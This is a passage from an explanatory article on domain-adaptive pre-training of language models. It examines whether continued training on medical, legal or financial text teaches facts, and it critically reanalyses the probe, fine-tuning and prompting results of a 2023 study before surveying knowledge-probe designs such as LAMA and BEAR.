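# Does continued training on a domain corpus teach a language model facts? What knowledge probes, fine-tuning and prompting each measure

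## Continued training on domain text and the question of what it teaches

Domain-adaptive pre-training (DAPT) takes a language model that has already trained on a broad mass of text, much of it from the web, and continues the same training on a large body of text from one field, such as medicine, law or finance. The model is called the base model before this step and the adapted model after it. Developers usually hope the adapted model will have learned the field's facts, such as which drug counteracts which, or what a command in a software manual does. This is hard to establish because training on a text changes several things in a model at once, and researchers cannot read a list of facts off the result. They have to infer what the model has learned from its behaviour on tests, and different tests give different answers.

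### Next-word training

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin set out the training procedure in the 2026 draft of their textbook chapter *Large Language Models*. At each position in a training text the model receives the true text so far and produces its probabilities. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next:

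loss at position *t* = −log *p*(token *t* | tokens 1 to *t* − 1)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training program averages these losses over a batch of text, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the average, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then it takes the next batch. Even after a bad prediction, the program feeds in the true token rather than the model's guess.

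Continued training needs no hand labeling, because the text itself contains the correct answers. But the loss gives a token that carries grammar, such as a comma, the same weight as one that carries a fact, such as the name of a drug.

Two more stages usually follow pre-training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, and in preference training, the developer rewards the responses that people prefer. DAPT can start from the pre-trained model or from one that has gone through these stages.

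### The same procedure on one field's text

DAPT keeps the pretraining loss and changes only the text, which is raw material such as journal articles, court judgments and manuals. The amount of text varies. In *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, Pak and Barati Farimani (2026) used about 50 million tokens, mostly from journal articles on industrial 3D printing. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) at the electronics company Hitachi had only 193 documents about one IT product, or about 18 million tokens.

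Standard continued training can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, a variant that takes less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Developers commonly mix general text into the domain text because training on one field alone can damage the model's earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The Hitachi group mixed 72 megabytes of product documents with 651 megabytes of general Japanese text, so nine tenths of its training text was general.

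Continued training produces a model with the same architecture, which people use exactly as they used the original. The new model contains no table of drugs or index of cases that one could check.

Jurafsky and Martin note that people also call continued training on domain text "finetuning". In work on domain adaptation, "fine-tuning" more often means a separate, later step of training on labelled examples of one task.

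### Origin in a study of text classification

*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Other researchers had already continued training models on text from single fields. Gururangan and colleagues tested four fields side by side to see whether a model already trained on a large, varied corpus still benefited.

Their model was RoBERTa, which had trained on 160 gigabytes of English text. RoBERTa is an older type of model that predicts words hidden at random within a passage and does not write replies to questions, whereas current chat models predict the next word. They trained it for roughly one pass over each of four collections: biomedical papers (7.55 billion tokens), computer science papers, news articles and Amazon reviews. On documents outside the training set, the loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99 for biomedicine, from 1.63 to 1.34 for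 computer science and from 2.10 to 1.93 for reviews. For news, which RoBERTa's original corpus already covered, it rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16.

They judged success by performance on classification tasks, though, with two tasks for each field. For each task, they added a small classifier on top of the model and trained both on labelled examples. As a control, they repeated this with a model adapted to a different field, such as product reviews for the biomedical tasks. The scores are five-run averages of F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

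| Field | Task | RoBERTa | Adapted to this field | Adapted to another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Relation between a chemical and a protein | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedicine | Role of each sentence in an abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science | Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science | Relation between scientific terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
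| News | Partisan or not | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News | Topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews | Helpful or not | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Reviews | Positive or negative | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

DAPT raised seven of the eight scores and lowered none. Some of the gains are uncertain. The citation task had 139 test examples, and the unadapted model's score on it varied by several points from run to run. The partisanship task had 65 test examples. But the control is convincing evidence that more text alone does not explain the improvement, since training on text from the wrong field lowered the score on five tasks.

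This result is weak evidence that RoBERTa learned facts about biomedicine, because the tasks require few of them. To decide whether a sentence in an abstract describes a method or a result, a model mostly needs to read the abstract, which it is given. A second experiment in the same study supports this interpretation. Gururangan and colleagues continued RoBERTa's training on only the unlabelled texts of the task itself, a far smaller collection, and on five of the eight tasks this beat training on text from the whole field. The abstracts from one task contain few of biomedicine's facts, but they show very well how people write abstracts. The study tested whether DAPT makes better classifiers and found that it does, but the claim that DAPT also teaches a model facts needs other evidence.

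### How far developers rely on it now

Developers of specialized models differ on whether to continue pre-training on domain text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They describe MedGemma, Google's open medical model, as having no text-based continued pre-training, while Intern-S1, a scientific model, had 5 trillion tokens of it.

The first description is accurate for text-only medical data but slightly imprecise otherwise. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, describes a 4-billion-parameter version that went through continued pre-training on the original general mixture plus medical images paired with text such as radiology reports. Google added no text-only medical data at that stage because the original mixture was already large and general. The 27-billion-parameter text version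 skipped the stage. Google added text-only medical data later, through distillation, in which a model trains to match the output probabilities of a larger one. The distillation data consisted of medical questions, about 200,000 of them synthetic. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same division between training stages.

*Intern-S1* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports continued training of Qwen3-235B on 5 trillion tokens of text, more than 2.5 trillion of them from scientific domains. The scientific text is over 300 times the size of the 2020 biomedical corpus.

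Companies also sell continued training as a service. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) lets customers start from early saved states of Amazon's Nova models and blend their own documents with Amazon's data. AWS, which sells this service as a remedy, warns that continued pre-training on proprietary data alone often leads to catastrophic forgetting. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* describes a comparable service from the French developer Mistral.

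### What one sentence could change

Whether any of this is worth the money depends on what a model takes from a page of domain text. Suppose the corpus contains this sentence:

*Idarucizumab reverses the anticoagulant effect of dabigatran.*

Dabigatran is a blood thinner and idarucizumab is its antidote. Training on the sentence, and on many like it, could have four separate effects.

(a) The fact is stored. This means the model can reproduce it in at least one setting, such as its original context. For example, given the words "Idarucizumab reverses the anticoagulant effect of", the adapted model puts a high probability on "dabigatran" where the base model did not. The model may have retained only a string of words. A current base model may well have the fact already, so only a comparison with the base model can show that the domain training added it.

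(b) The fact becomes accessible, which means the model also gives the stored fact when someone asks for it in new wordings. A doctor will ask something like "My patient takes dabigatran and is bleeding badly; what can I give?" rather than type the first half of a sentence from a journal. That question shares one content word with the journal sentence. It also requires the model to produce idarucizumab from dabigatran, the reverse of what it predicted during training.

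The gap between (a) and (b) can be large even in the strongest general models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the tested facts. The same models failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts directly, and 11 to 12% even when they could reason before answering. How hard an encoded fact was to recall depended on how well known it was and on the direction of the question.

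(c) The model adapts to the field's vocabulary and style. The sentence is also evidence that a drug name tends to follow "anticoagulant effect of", and that medical prose is terse and impersonal. After enough such sentences, the model predicts medical text better and writes more like a journal. It could improve in both ways without retaining which antidote goes with which drug.

(d) The answer format shifts. Answer format means the form of a response (its length, layout and way of naming a choice) as distinct from its content. For example, a program that scores a four-option test may look only for a letter. The base model prints "B". After training on a billion tokens of journal prose, the adapted model might write a paragraph on bleeding risk that names the right drug but never prints a letter, and the program would mark it wrong. Conversely, if the domain text includes exam questions with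 lettered answers, the score may rise even though the model has gained no facts.

### Why a single score mixes them

A lower training loss on medical text is compatible with (a), with (c), and with any mix of the two. Suppose the sentence is ten tokens long, "dabigatran" counts as one of them, and training raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The loss at that position drops by 3.9, so the average over the sentence drops by 0.39. The average would drop by the same amount if the model learned nothing about antidotes but the probability it gave each of the ten tokens rose by a factor of about 1.5.

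Scores on finished answers have the same problem, and in one experiment style and factual knowledge levelled off at different times. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical text. They merged each with its original to preserve its ability to follow instructions, and tested 18 saved stages of every run. When another AI model compared the answers with those of the original model, the adapted models reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, whereas accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. To check whether the judging model was responsible for the earlier plateau, they also measured how far the mix of words in the answers had moved from the original model's, which settled after 1.9 billion tokens.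 The timing estimates are rough because only six models allowed the comparison between judged quality and accuracy, and the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06). But the judge's separate marks for clarity and engagement also levelled off early, while its marks for factuality kept rising. Using only the judge's preferences to decide when to stop would have ended training at about two billion tokens, when the style of the answers had largely settled but the model was still gaining medical knowledge.

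Tsunokake and colleagues measured storage and access separately. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the product manuals, then on question-and-answer pairs generated from those manuals. As a sign of storage, they measured how predictable the relevant passages were to the model. To measure access, they tested how often it correctly answered closed-book questions about the passages, meaning questions whose answers are not in the prompt and must come from the weights. The passages were more predictable after one pass over the question-and-answer pairs than after three, but the best closed-book accuracy was slightly lower.

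They also gave the model ten real customer questions, hard enough that the service desk had passed them on to experts. The adapted model succeeded in 39% of attempts, and the base model did about as well when the researchers pasted the relevant facts into its prompt. The adapted model was evidently supplying those facts from its own weights, but had trouble reasoning from them and composing a full answer. Ten questions is a small sample, but without the comparison, the 39% would have looked like a failure to learn the manuals.

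### Three measurements

Researchers mostly rely on three kinds of test to judge what DAPT has taught.

A knowledge probe tests whether a model holds a fact by using a task that resembles its training, without changing its weights. For example, the tester might supply "Idarucizumab reverses the anticoagulant effect of" and read off the probability of "dabigatran", so the model doesn't have to write anything.

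A prompting score is the model's accuracy on questions asked with or without a few worked examples, and without further training. To score high on closed-book questions, the model must be able to recall the facts, and often must also answer in a form that the scoring program can recognise.

A fine-tuning gain is how much better the adapted model scores than the base model after both have trained on the same labelled task, as in the 2020 study. The labelled examples teach both models the answer format, which removes one alternative explanation for the gain, but a model can also score higher because it knows the field's language without knowing its facts.

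In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) tested the same adapted models with knowledge probes, fine-tuning and prompting, and got conflicting results.

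## The 2023 experiment that used all three measurements

Cheng and colleagues first posted their study in September 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Gururangan and colleagues had shown that DAPT makes better classifiers, and Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether it also helps models that write text and answer prompts. They concluded that raw domain text gives such a model knowledge but damages its ability to answer questions. Their average scores suggest both effects, but their scores for individual tasks are fairly good evidence of the damage and only weak evidence of new knowledge.

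### A short run through three corpora

The base model was LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. It has 7 billion parameters, had no instruction tuning, and is weak by current standards. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy on abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, one on US court opinions, and one on a year of news about more than 7,000 stocks. Each run took 10,000 steps, with a batch of 32 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens at each step:

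10,000 × 32 × 2,048 ≈ 0.66 billion tokens

This assumes that 32 is the total batch size, which is almost certainly right. If it were the batch size on each of the 32 graphics processors, the model would have trained on 21 billion tokens, and doing that in the reported 24 hours would take more than twice the arithmetic those processors can do at their theoretical peak.

| Field | Tokens in the corpus | Documents | Share covered by 0.66 billion tokens |
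|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 5.4 billion | 15.5 million | 12% |
| Finance | 1.2 billion | 1.1 million | 55% |
| Law | 16.7 billion | 3.6 million | 4% |

The model trained on only about one in eight of the abstracts and one in 25 of the court opinions. A fact that appeared in only one abstract had roughly a one-in-eight chance of being in the training text, and would then appear only once. The German medical models that Doll and colleagues trained typically needed over five times as much text to make most of their gain in multiple-choice accuracy. We should therefore expect a small gain in knowledge here, which would be weak evidence of what a longer run could teach.

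### The average scores

Cheng and colleagues compared each adapted model with the base model on five biomedical tasks, five financial tasks and three legal ones. They ran knowledge probes for biomedicine and law, but lacked the labelled data to build one for finance.

| Measurement | Field | Base model | Adapted model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Biomedicine | 44.2 | 41.7 | −2.5 |
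| Prompting | Finance | 58.6 | 57.6 | −1.0 |
| Prompting | Law | 34.2 | 35.0 | +0.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Biomedicine | 64.2 | 66.5 | +2.3 |
| Fine-tuning | Finance | 79.9 | 80.9 | +1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Law | 42.0 | 45.4 | +3.4 |
| Knowledge probe | Biomedicine | 36.5 | 36.9 | +0.4 |
| Knowledge probe | Law | 45.0 | 45.6 | +0.6 |

The researchers concluded that the adapted models know more about each field because they do better after fine-tuning in all three. The adapted models do worse when prompted in two of the fields, and given that conclusion, the researchers attributed the drop to a reduced ability to handle prompts. The probes resemble the models' original training, so they should avoid this problem, and the adapted models do better on them too. The researchers wrote in their abstract that raw training "endows the model with domain knowledge, but drastically hurts its prompting ability".

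The argument holds only if the fine-tuning gains and the probe gains are signs of knowledge. "Drastically" is also a strong word for average drops of 2.5 points and 1 point, and the average for law rose, although some individual tasks fell much further.

### Where the fine-tuning gains come from

For fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues used one fixed template to turn each task's labelled examples into questions and answers, then trained each model on them for a single pass. The biomedical results look very different when separated by task.

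| Biomedical task | Prompted: base | Prompted: adapted | Fine-tuned: base | Fine-tuned: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA: answer a research question from a supplied passage | 59.6 | 52.6 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| ChemProt: name the relation between a chemical and a protein in a sentence | 31.4 | 26.6 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| MQP: decide whether two medical questions ask the same thing | 50.7 | 49.2 | 55.4 | 65.6 |
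| RCT: name the role of a sentence in an abstract | 45.1 | 46.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| USMLE: answer a question from the US medical licensing exam | 34.5 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

The five fine-tuning gains add up to 11.7 points, and 10.2 of them (87%) come from MQP. Without MQP, the average rises from 66.4 to 66.8.

MQP is a poor test of whether a model knows medical facts. The model sees two questions and has to say whether they mean the same thing, which takes some medical vocabulary and an ability to compare sentences. With two possible answers, guessing would score about 50, and the base model reached only 55.4 after fine-tuning, so it had hardly learned the task. At that stage, a modest difference in how quickly two models learn the task can produce a ten-point gap, and repeating the same training might give a rather different one. The paper reports one score per task, with no spread over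 repeated runs.

The legal gain is even more concentrated. The legal average has five components, because two of the three tasks each contribute two versions of the F1 score. The five changes sum to 17.1 points, and 17.0 of those come from SCOTUS. This task gives the model a US Supreme Court opinion and asks for its issue area, such as criminal procedure, civil rights or federal taxation. The labels follow the Supreme Court Database. A model can identify the area by reading the opinion, without recalling any law.

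The SCOTUS test also seems to have been tiny. Its micro-F1 score, which here equals the percentage of right answers, rose from 31.7 to 36.7. The paper's six micro-F1 scores for versions of LLaMA-7B are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 test opinions. Cheng and colleagues share their data on Hugging Face under the name AdaptLLM, which they also gave to their improved models. The test file there, in *law-tasks*, is only 213 kilobytes, so it can't hold many opinions. If there were 60, the five-point rise amounts to three more right answers.

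The second SCOTUS score, macro-F1, rose from 14.0 to 26.0. It averages the F1 scores of the separate issue areas, so an area with one opinion counts as much as an area with twenty. With so few opinions, one more right answer in a rare area can raise the score by several points, so the rise is weak evidence of improvement.

In finance, the largest gain was 3.8 points, on finding the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. All five financial tasks give the model the text it needs.

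Of the thirteen tasks, the licensing exam tests medical facts most directly because only its questions are closed-book, with no accompanying text. The adapted model scored 0.5 points above the base model after fine-tuning and 1.0 point below it when prompted. Neither model was strong. When prompted, LLaMA-7B scored 34.5, while Pythia-70M, a language model a hundredth of its size, scored 24.0. The exam results are not good evidence that the adapted model had learned much medicine or lost any.

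### The medical probe

The probes are therefore the main evidence for new knowledge. For medicine, Cheng and colleagues started with the 193,155 multiple-choice questions described in *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), which cover 21 subjects and come from Indian medical entrance exams. They wanted items that look like ordinary text with the end missing, so they removed every item that began with a word such as "What" or "Who", ended in a question mark, colon or dash, or had a blank in the middle. They would keep an item like "The antidote to dabigatran is".

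The model reads the unfinished sentence without any worked examples. A program computes the probability that the model assigns to each option as the continuation, adjusts for the number of tokens, and takes the option with the highest value as the answer. This method, called likelihood scoring, doesn't require the model to write an answer. The sentence also contains no answer to copy, so the probe tests recall in the relevant sense.

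The gain was 0.4 points, from 36.5 to 36.9. Is that more than chance? The paper does not state which part of MedMCQA the items came from or how many survived the filter. However, the authors later released the items as AdaptLLM's *med_knowledge_prob*, and the accompanying page, AdaptLLM's *Adapting LLMs to Domains via Continual Pre-Training*, describes them as the set used in the paper. There are about 23,500. That would be plenty, except that the reported score is a plain average over the 21 subjects, and the subjects differ enormously in size. Anatomy has about 2,900 items and orthopaedics has six. One orthopaedics answer therefore moves the score by

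100 × (1/6) × (1/21) ≈ 0.8 points,

which is twice the reported gain.

One can estimate the noise more generally. Suppose that continued training changed 10% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and did so at random. If subject *s* has *n*ₛ items, the standard error of the change in the average is

(1/21) × √(sum over subjects of 0.10/*n*ₛ) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 points.

The 10% is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it much. At 5%, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gain of 0.4. Pooling all 23,500 items and counting right answers instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points, and a gain of 0.4 would then be harder to attribute to chance. Anyone with the two models and the released items could do this calculation.

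Reusing the probe on other models is a problem if they were fine-tuned on MedMCQA, because they will have been trained on many of the answers. *Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Classification of Medical Subjects* (2024) reports that MedMCQA has about 183,000 training questions, 6,000 development questions and 4,000 test questions. The probe is larger than the development and test sets combined, so more than half of it must come from the training questions.

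Even if there were a clear gain, its source would be unknown. Cheng and colleagues did not match the exam items to the abstracts, and the model was trained on only an eighth of the abstracts, so nobody knows how many of the tested facts were in the text it trained on.

### The legal probe

The legal probe uses LEDGAR, a collection of contract provisions, each labeled with one of 100 topics. Cheng and colleagues gave the model each provision followed by "The topic is" and scored four candidate topics by likelihood. The candidates were the true label and three others drawn at random.

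The legal probe is laid out like the medical one but tests a different ability, because the prompt contains the contract text. If a provision says that the laws of New York shall govern the agreement, the model can pick "Governing Law" just by knowing what the words mean. The rise from 45.0 to 45.6 may well be real, since AdaptLLM's *law_knowledge_prob* contains at least 10,000 items, which makes noise less of a worry than in medicine. It would show that the model labels legal text slightly better, but it is not evidence that the model recalls more law. The training corpus also consisted of court opinions rather than contracts.

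### What got worse when the models were prompted

The drop in the biomedical prompting score has better support. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the raw abstracts, and its average fell even more, from 48.6 to 44.7. In both sizes, the score on PubMedQA's passage-based questions fell most, by 7.0 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger. The ChemProt score fell by 4.8 in both, and the closed-book exam score by 1.0 and 0.1. Because scores fell mainly on tasks that gave the model the relevant text, forgotten medical facts are an unlikely cause.

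The adapted models' scores cannot be mainly due to the scoring program missing correct answers because of how they were written. For any task with a fixed set of options, Cheng and colleagues used likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing. Only two of the thirteen tasks, financial question answering and finding names, called for free text, and scores on those changed by half a point or less.

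General benchmarks in the appendices give a better clue. In one, the model must decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. After training on biomedical abstracts, its accuracy rose from 56.0 to 62.7, while its F1 score for finding duplicates fell from 34.0 to 3.0. Both can happen together if most pairs are not duplicates and the model has begun to answer "no" almost every time. On a similar test with sentences from news articles, the F1 score fell from 17.0 to zero, which means the model correctly identified no paraphrases. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy dropped from 30.7 to 9.4. Random guessing would score higher even with three options, so the model must have acquired a preference for a wrong one.

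Meanwhile, the same model's accuracy on closed-book school science questions, which were also multiple-choice, barely changed, going from 58.5 to 59.2 on the easier set and from 37.3 to 36.7 on the harder one. Biomedical training seems to have had little effect on the model's knowledge of general facts but to have disrupted how it chose between short labels such as "yes" and "no". This would fit the drop on PubMedQA, though the paper does not break down the model's answers there.

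Cheng and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the domain text. To check, they searched each corpus for a sentence that begins with a question word and ends in a question mark, followed by another sentence. These pairs made up 490 of every million tokens in a general web corpus, 237 in the financial news, 22.5 in the abstracts and 0.8 in the court opinions. Training on the abstracts therefore gives a model little practice at answering questions.

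The explanation is plausible, but the results from the three fields don't fit it. Law had by far the fewest question-and-answer pairs, yet it was the only field where the average prompting score rose. Most of the rise came from spotting unfair terms in online contracts, where the score went from 65.8 to 72.0, while the score on SCOTUS, another legal task, fell. After the same legal training, a different base model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, fell from 35.9 to 35.0. The three corpora differ in many other ways, so the counts of pairs can't show whether the explanation is right.

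### Reading-comprehension texts

If domain text lacks questions and answers, one can add some. Cheng and colleagues wrote a program that turns each raw document into what they call a reading-comprehension text, which is the original passage followed by exercises about it. Cheng, Huang and Wei, in *Adapting Large Language Models via Reading Comprehension*, the slides for their conference talk, show the conversion on an abstract about cancer of the vocal cords, titled "Glottic Carcinoma in Young Patients". It goes like this:

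1. The program cuts the document to its first 1,800 tokens, to leave room for exercises in a sequence of 2,048.
2. It searches for certain patterns, mostly connecting words. In this abstract it finds "Therefore", "due to" and "In contrast", and it also picks up the title and some long technical words.
3. It puts each match into a template. The title becomes the answer to "What is a summary?". The words after "due to" become the answer to a question about a cause. For "In contrast", the exercise is to write a sentence that contradicts the earlier one, and the answer is the sentence that follows in the abstract. For "Therefore", the exercise is to say whether the first sentence entails the second, and the answer is "Yes".
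4. It attaches the exercises to the passage with a phrase such as "Answer questions based on the article:". The model then trains on the whole sequence with the usual next-word loss.

Each document yields about two exercises on average. Since no person or language model has to write them, the method is practical for millions of documents.

It is also crude. In the example, the first sentence states that more patients with this cancer are young, and the second reports an investigation of patients aged 30 or under. The observation is a reason for the investigation but does not entail it, but the model still trains on the answer "Yes". Exercises like this can hardly teach sound inference. Even so, the prompting scores dropped substantially when Cheng and colleagues removed the entailment exercises, only a small part of the total, from the biomedical mix. The researchers suggest that the scores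 dropped because no other type of exercise asks the model to choose a label. If that is right, the benefit came from practice with the form of the task, since many of the labels were wrong.

The answers to the exercises are nearly always in the passage just above, so the model can lower its loss by copying. It therefore gets practice at using text it can see, but very little at recalling facts from documents it read much earlier in training.

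For the final models, Cheng and colleagues mixed these texts with general instructions, which are requests paired with good responses on many subjects, drawn from three public collections. They tried several proportions and settled on equal parts for biomedicine and law, and two parts instructions to one part domain text for finance. In June 2024, according to AdaptLLM, they released a successor method that uses a language model to write the questions and answers for each document.

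### How much of the repair needs domain text

The full mix raised the average prompting score above the base model's in all three fields. To find out which ingredient caused the improvement, Cheng and colleagues also trained models on each one alone.

| Training text | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw domain text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
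| Reading-comprehension texts | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw domain text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Reading-comprehension texts and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

The row for general instructions only is the most informative, because those models received no text from the field. In finance, this training raised the score 3.6 points above the base model, which is 75% of the 4.8-point gain from the full mix. In law, it also gained 3.6 points, or 84% of the full mix's 4.3. A developer who saw only the final scores might therefore credit the financial and legal corpora with an improvement that comes mostly from general practice at following instructions. Adding raw legal text to the instructions lowered the score from 37.8 to 34.7.

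Biomedicine is different. Instructions alone left the model 0.9 points below the base model, and the full mix finished 3.1 points above it. The biomedical text was clearly doing something. But it does not seem to have been supplying facts for the exam:

| Biomedical task, prompted | Base model | Full mix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 59.6 | 63.3 | +3.7 |
| ChemProt | 31.4 | 35.2 | +3.8 |
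| MQP | 50.7 | 54.4 | +3.7 |
| RCT | 45.1 | 50.4 | +5.3 |
| USMLE | 34.5 | 33.1 | −1.4 |

Scores rose on all four tasks that show the model a text and fell on the closed-book exam. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the exam score also fell, from 34.7 to 34.0, while the average rose by 5.6 points. The pattern was less consistent for that model, because RCT also fell, from 56.7 to 50.4, and most of the rise came from MQP, which went from 49.3 to 73.0. Stored facts might still have contributed to the gains on the tasks that supply a text, since knowing what a chemical does makes it easier to see how it relates to a protein in a sentence. But familiarity with the language of abstracts would produce the same pattern, and it probably accounts for more of the gains.

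The exam score did rise, from 29.1 to 33.4, when Cheng and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA-2-Chat, a model that had already been through instruction and preference training. But LLaMA-2-Chat had started more than five points below LLaMA-7B, an older model without that training. This makes it more likely that something about the chat format was lowering its score and that the exercises partly corrected this, though the model may also have gained medical knowledge. They did not train LLaMA-2-Chat on raw text or on instructions alone for comparison.

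The exam score after fine-tuning is perhaps the study's best evidence that biomedical training helped with closed-book questions. It was 38.5 for the base model, 39.0 after training on raw text and 41.0 after training on reading-comprehension texts. But the last two models scored almost the same on the medical probe (36.9 and 36.8), so the extra two points on the exam probably come from the reading-comprehension exercises rather than from knowing more facts. Cheng and colleagues explain the fine-tuning results in general in a similar way. They say that varied exercises work like instruction tuning and make it easier for a model to learn the next task.

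MedAlpaca, a version of LLaMA that another group had fine-tuned on medical questions and answers, scored higher than the full mix on the exam at both model sizes (36.7 against 33.1, and 41.2 against 34.0). The full mix had the higher average over the five tasks at both sizes, even though it did worse on the exam, which was the only closed-book task.

On the legal probe, training on reading-comprehension texts raised the score from 45.0 to 46.4, a somewhat larger gain than raw text produced. Cheng and colleagues report prompting scores but no probe scores for the models trained only on general instructions, which read no medicine or law. If those models gained as much on the two probes, the gains would not be due to the domain text.

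## Knowledge probes: how they work and what they can show

The medical probe from 2023 is one of several designs. They differ in what the tester gives the model, what a program computes, and what result counts as knowing a fact. The choice of design affects comparisons of a model before and after domain training, because under some designs a model can score higher after learning only the field's vocabulary or style.

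### Filling in a blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced a widely used probe called LAMA. It starts from database facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A hand-written template turns each fact into a sentence with the object missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model assigns a probability to every entry in a fixed list of about 21,000 tokens, and the fact counts as known if the correct object gets the highest probability.

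The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that predicts hidden words, ranked the right answer first 32.3% of the time. But a baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for the relation scored 22.0%, so a model could reach much of BERT's score without having learned any facts about the individual subjects.

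Petroni and colleagues regarded the score as a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge, since they tried only one wording per relation and another might have worked better. They also limited the answers to single tokens, which would exclude most drug names. BERT-large ranked the right answer among its top ten about 60% of the time.

The score can also be too high, because a model can get some facts right by guessing common answers. In the original test, the five most common answers to a relation covered 48% of its facts on average. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which every possible answer to a relation was correct equally often and the top five covered only 8%. BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% on their run of the original test to 16.5% on the new one. BERT gave much the same answers to the new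 questions, with its five most frequent answers making up 58% of its predictions on the original test and 52% on the new one.

The template's wording strongly affected those answers. When the test was about where people had worked, the template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second template is about birthplace, but the cities it brings up happen to match more of the test's answers.

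Cao and colleagues also put ten solved examples in front of each sentence, which raised the score from 30.4% to 36.2%. Among candidates of the right type, such as cities when the answer was a city, the correct answer ranked higher with the examples in 33% of cases, lower in 31%, and the same in the rest. The examples helped BERT produce the right type of answer, but not choose the correct answer within that type.

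Domain training could have the same effect by teaching a model which drugs are common answers but not which antidote reverses which drug. Guessing surely explains less of a strong current model's total score than it does for BERT, which is small and old. But the gain from domain training is often only a point or two, and better guessing could easily produce that much. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists further criticisms from research after LAMA, including that names can give answers away and that models answer inconsistently when the tester rewords or negates a sentence.

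### Ranking complete statements

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) replaces the blank with a choice between complete statements. For the capital of Uganda, one statement has Kampala and the others have the capitals of other countries, such as Thimphu and Buenos Aires. The probe computes the probability the model gives to each whole statement, and counts the model as knowing the fact if the true statement gets the highest probability.

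The BEAR probe has 7,731 facts across 60 relations. The wrong options for each fact are answers to other facts in the same relation, so a model gains nothing from guessing the right type of answer. The answers are balanced so that always choosing the same one doesn't help, and they can be several tokens long. The method works for models that fill blanks and models that predict the next word, and Wiland and colleagues used it to compare 22 models.

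In *LM-Pub-Quiz*, a paper on software for running it, the same group (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2024) used the test to measure the effect of continuing to train RoBERTa and GPT-2 on arXiv abstracts, on literary texts, and on Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia text raised the overall scores most, as one would expect from a test built on Wikidata. The abstracts raised GPT-2's score on scientific relations, and the literary texts raised RoBERTa's scores on biography and sports. The gain in sports is probably due to chance or to something like better handling of names, because the literary texts came from a British Library collection of books printed mostly in the nineteenth century, which can't describe the careers of many athletes in Wikidata.

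Another of their experiments shows how a blank-filling probe can exaggerate forgetting. They continued training BERT on scientific abstracts from ten fields, two at a time, and tested it on LAMA's Wikidata facts along the way. The blank-filling score fell proportionally much further than the score for choosing among fixed options. By the end, BERT's top three words for completing "The native language of Marie Curie is" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". These words continue the sentence in the style of an abstract, so they are poor evidence that the model had lost the association with Polish. Offering only languages as options removes most of this effect, so fixed options are better for comparing a model before and after training.

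### Correcting for length

Options of different lengths need some adjustment. The probability of an option is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token tends to make it smaller. The common remedy is to take the geometric mean, which gives the length-normalised likelihood:

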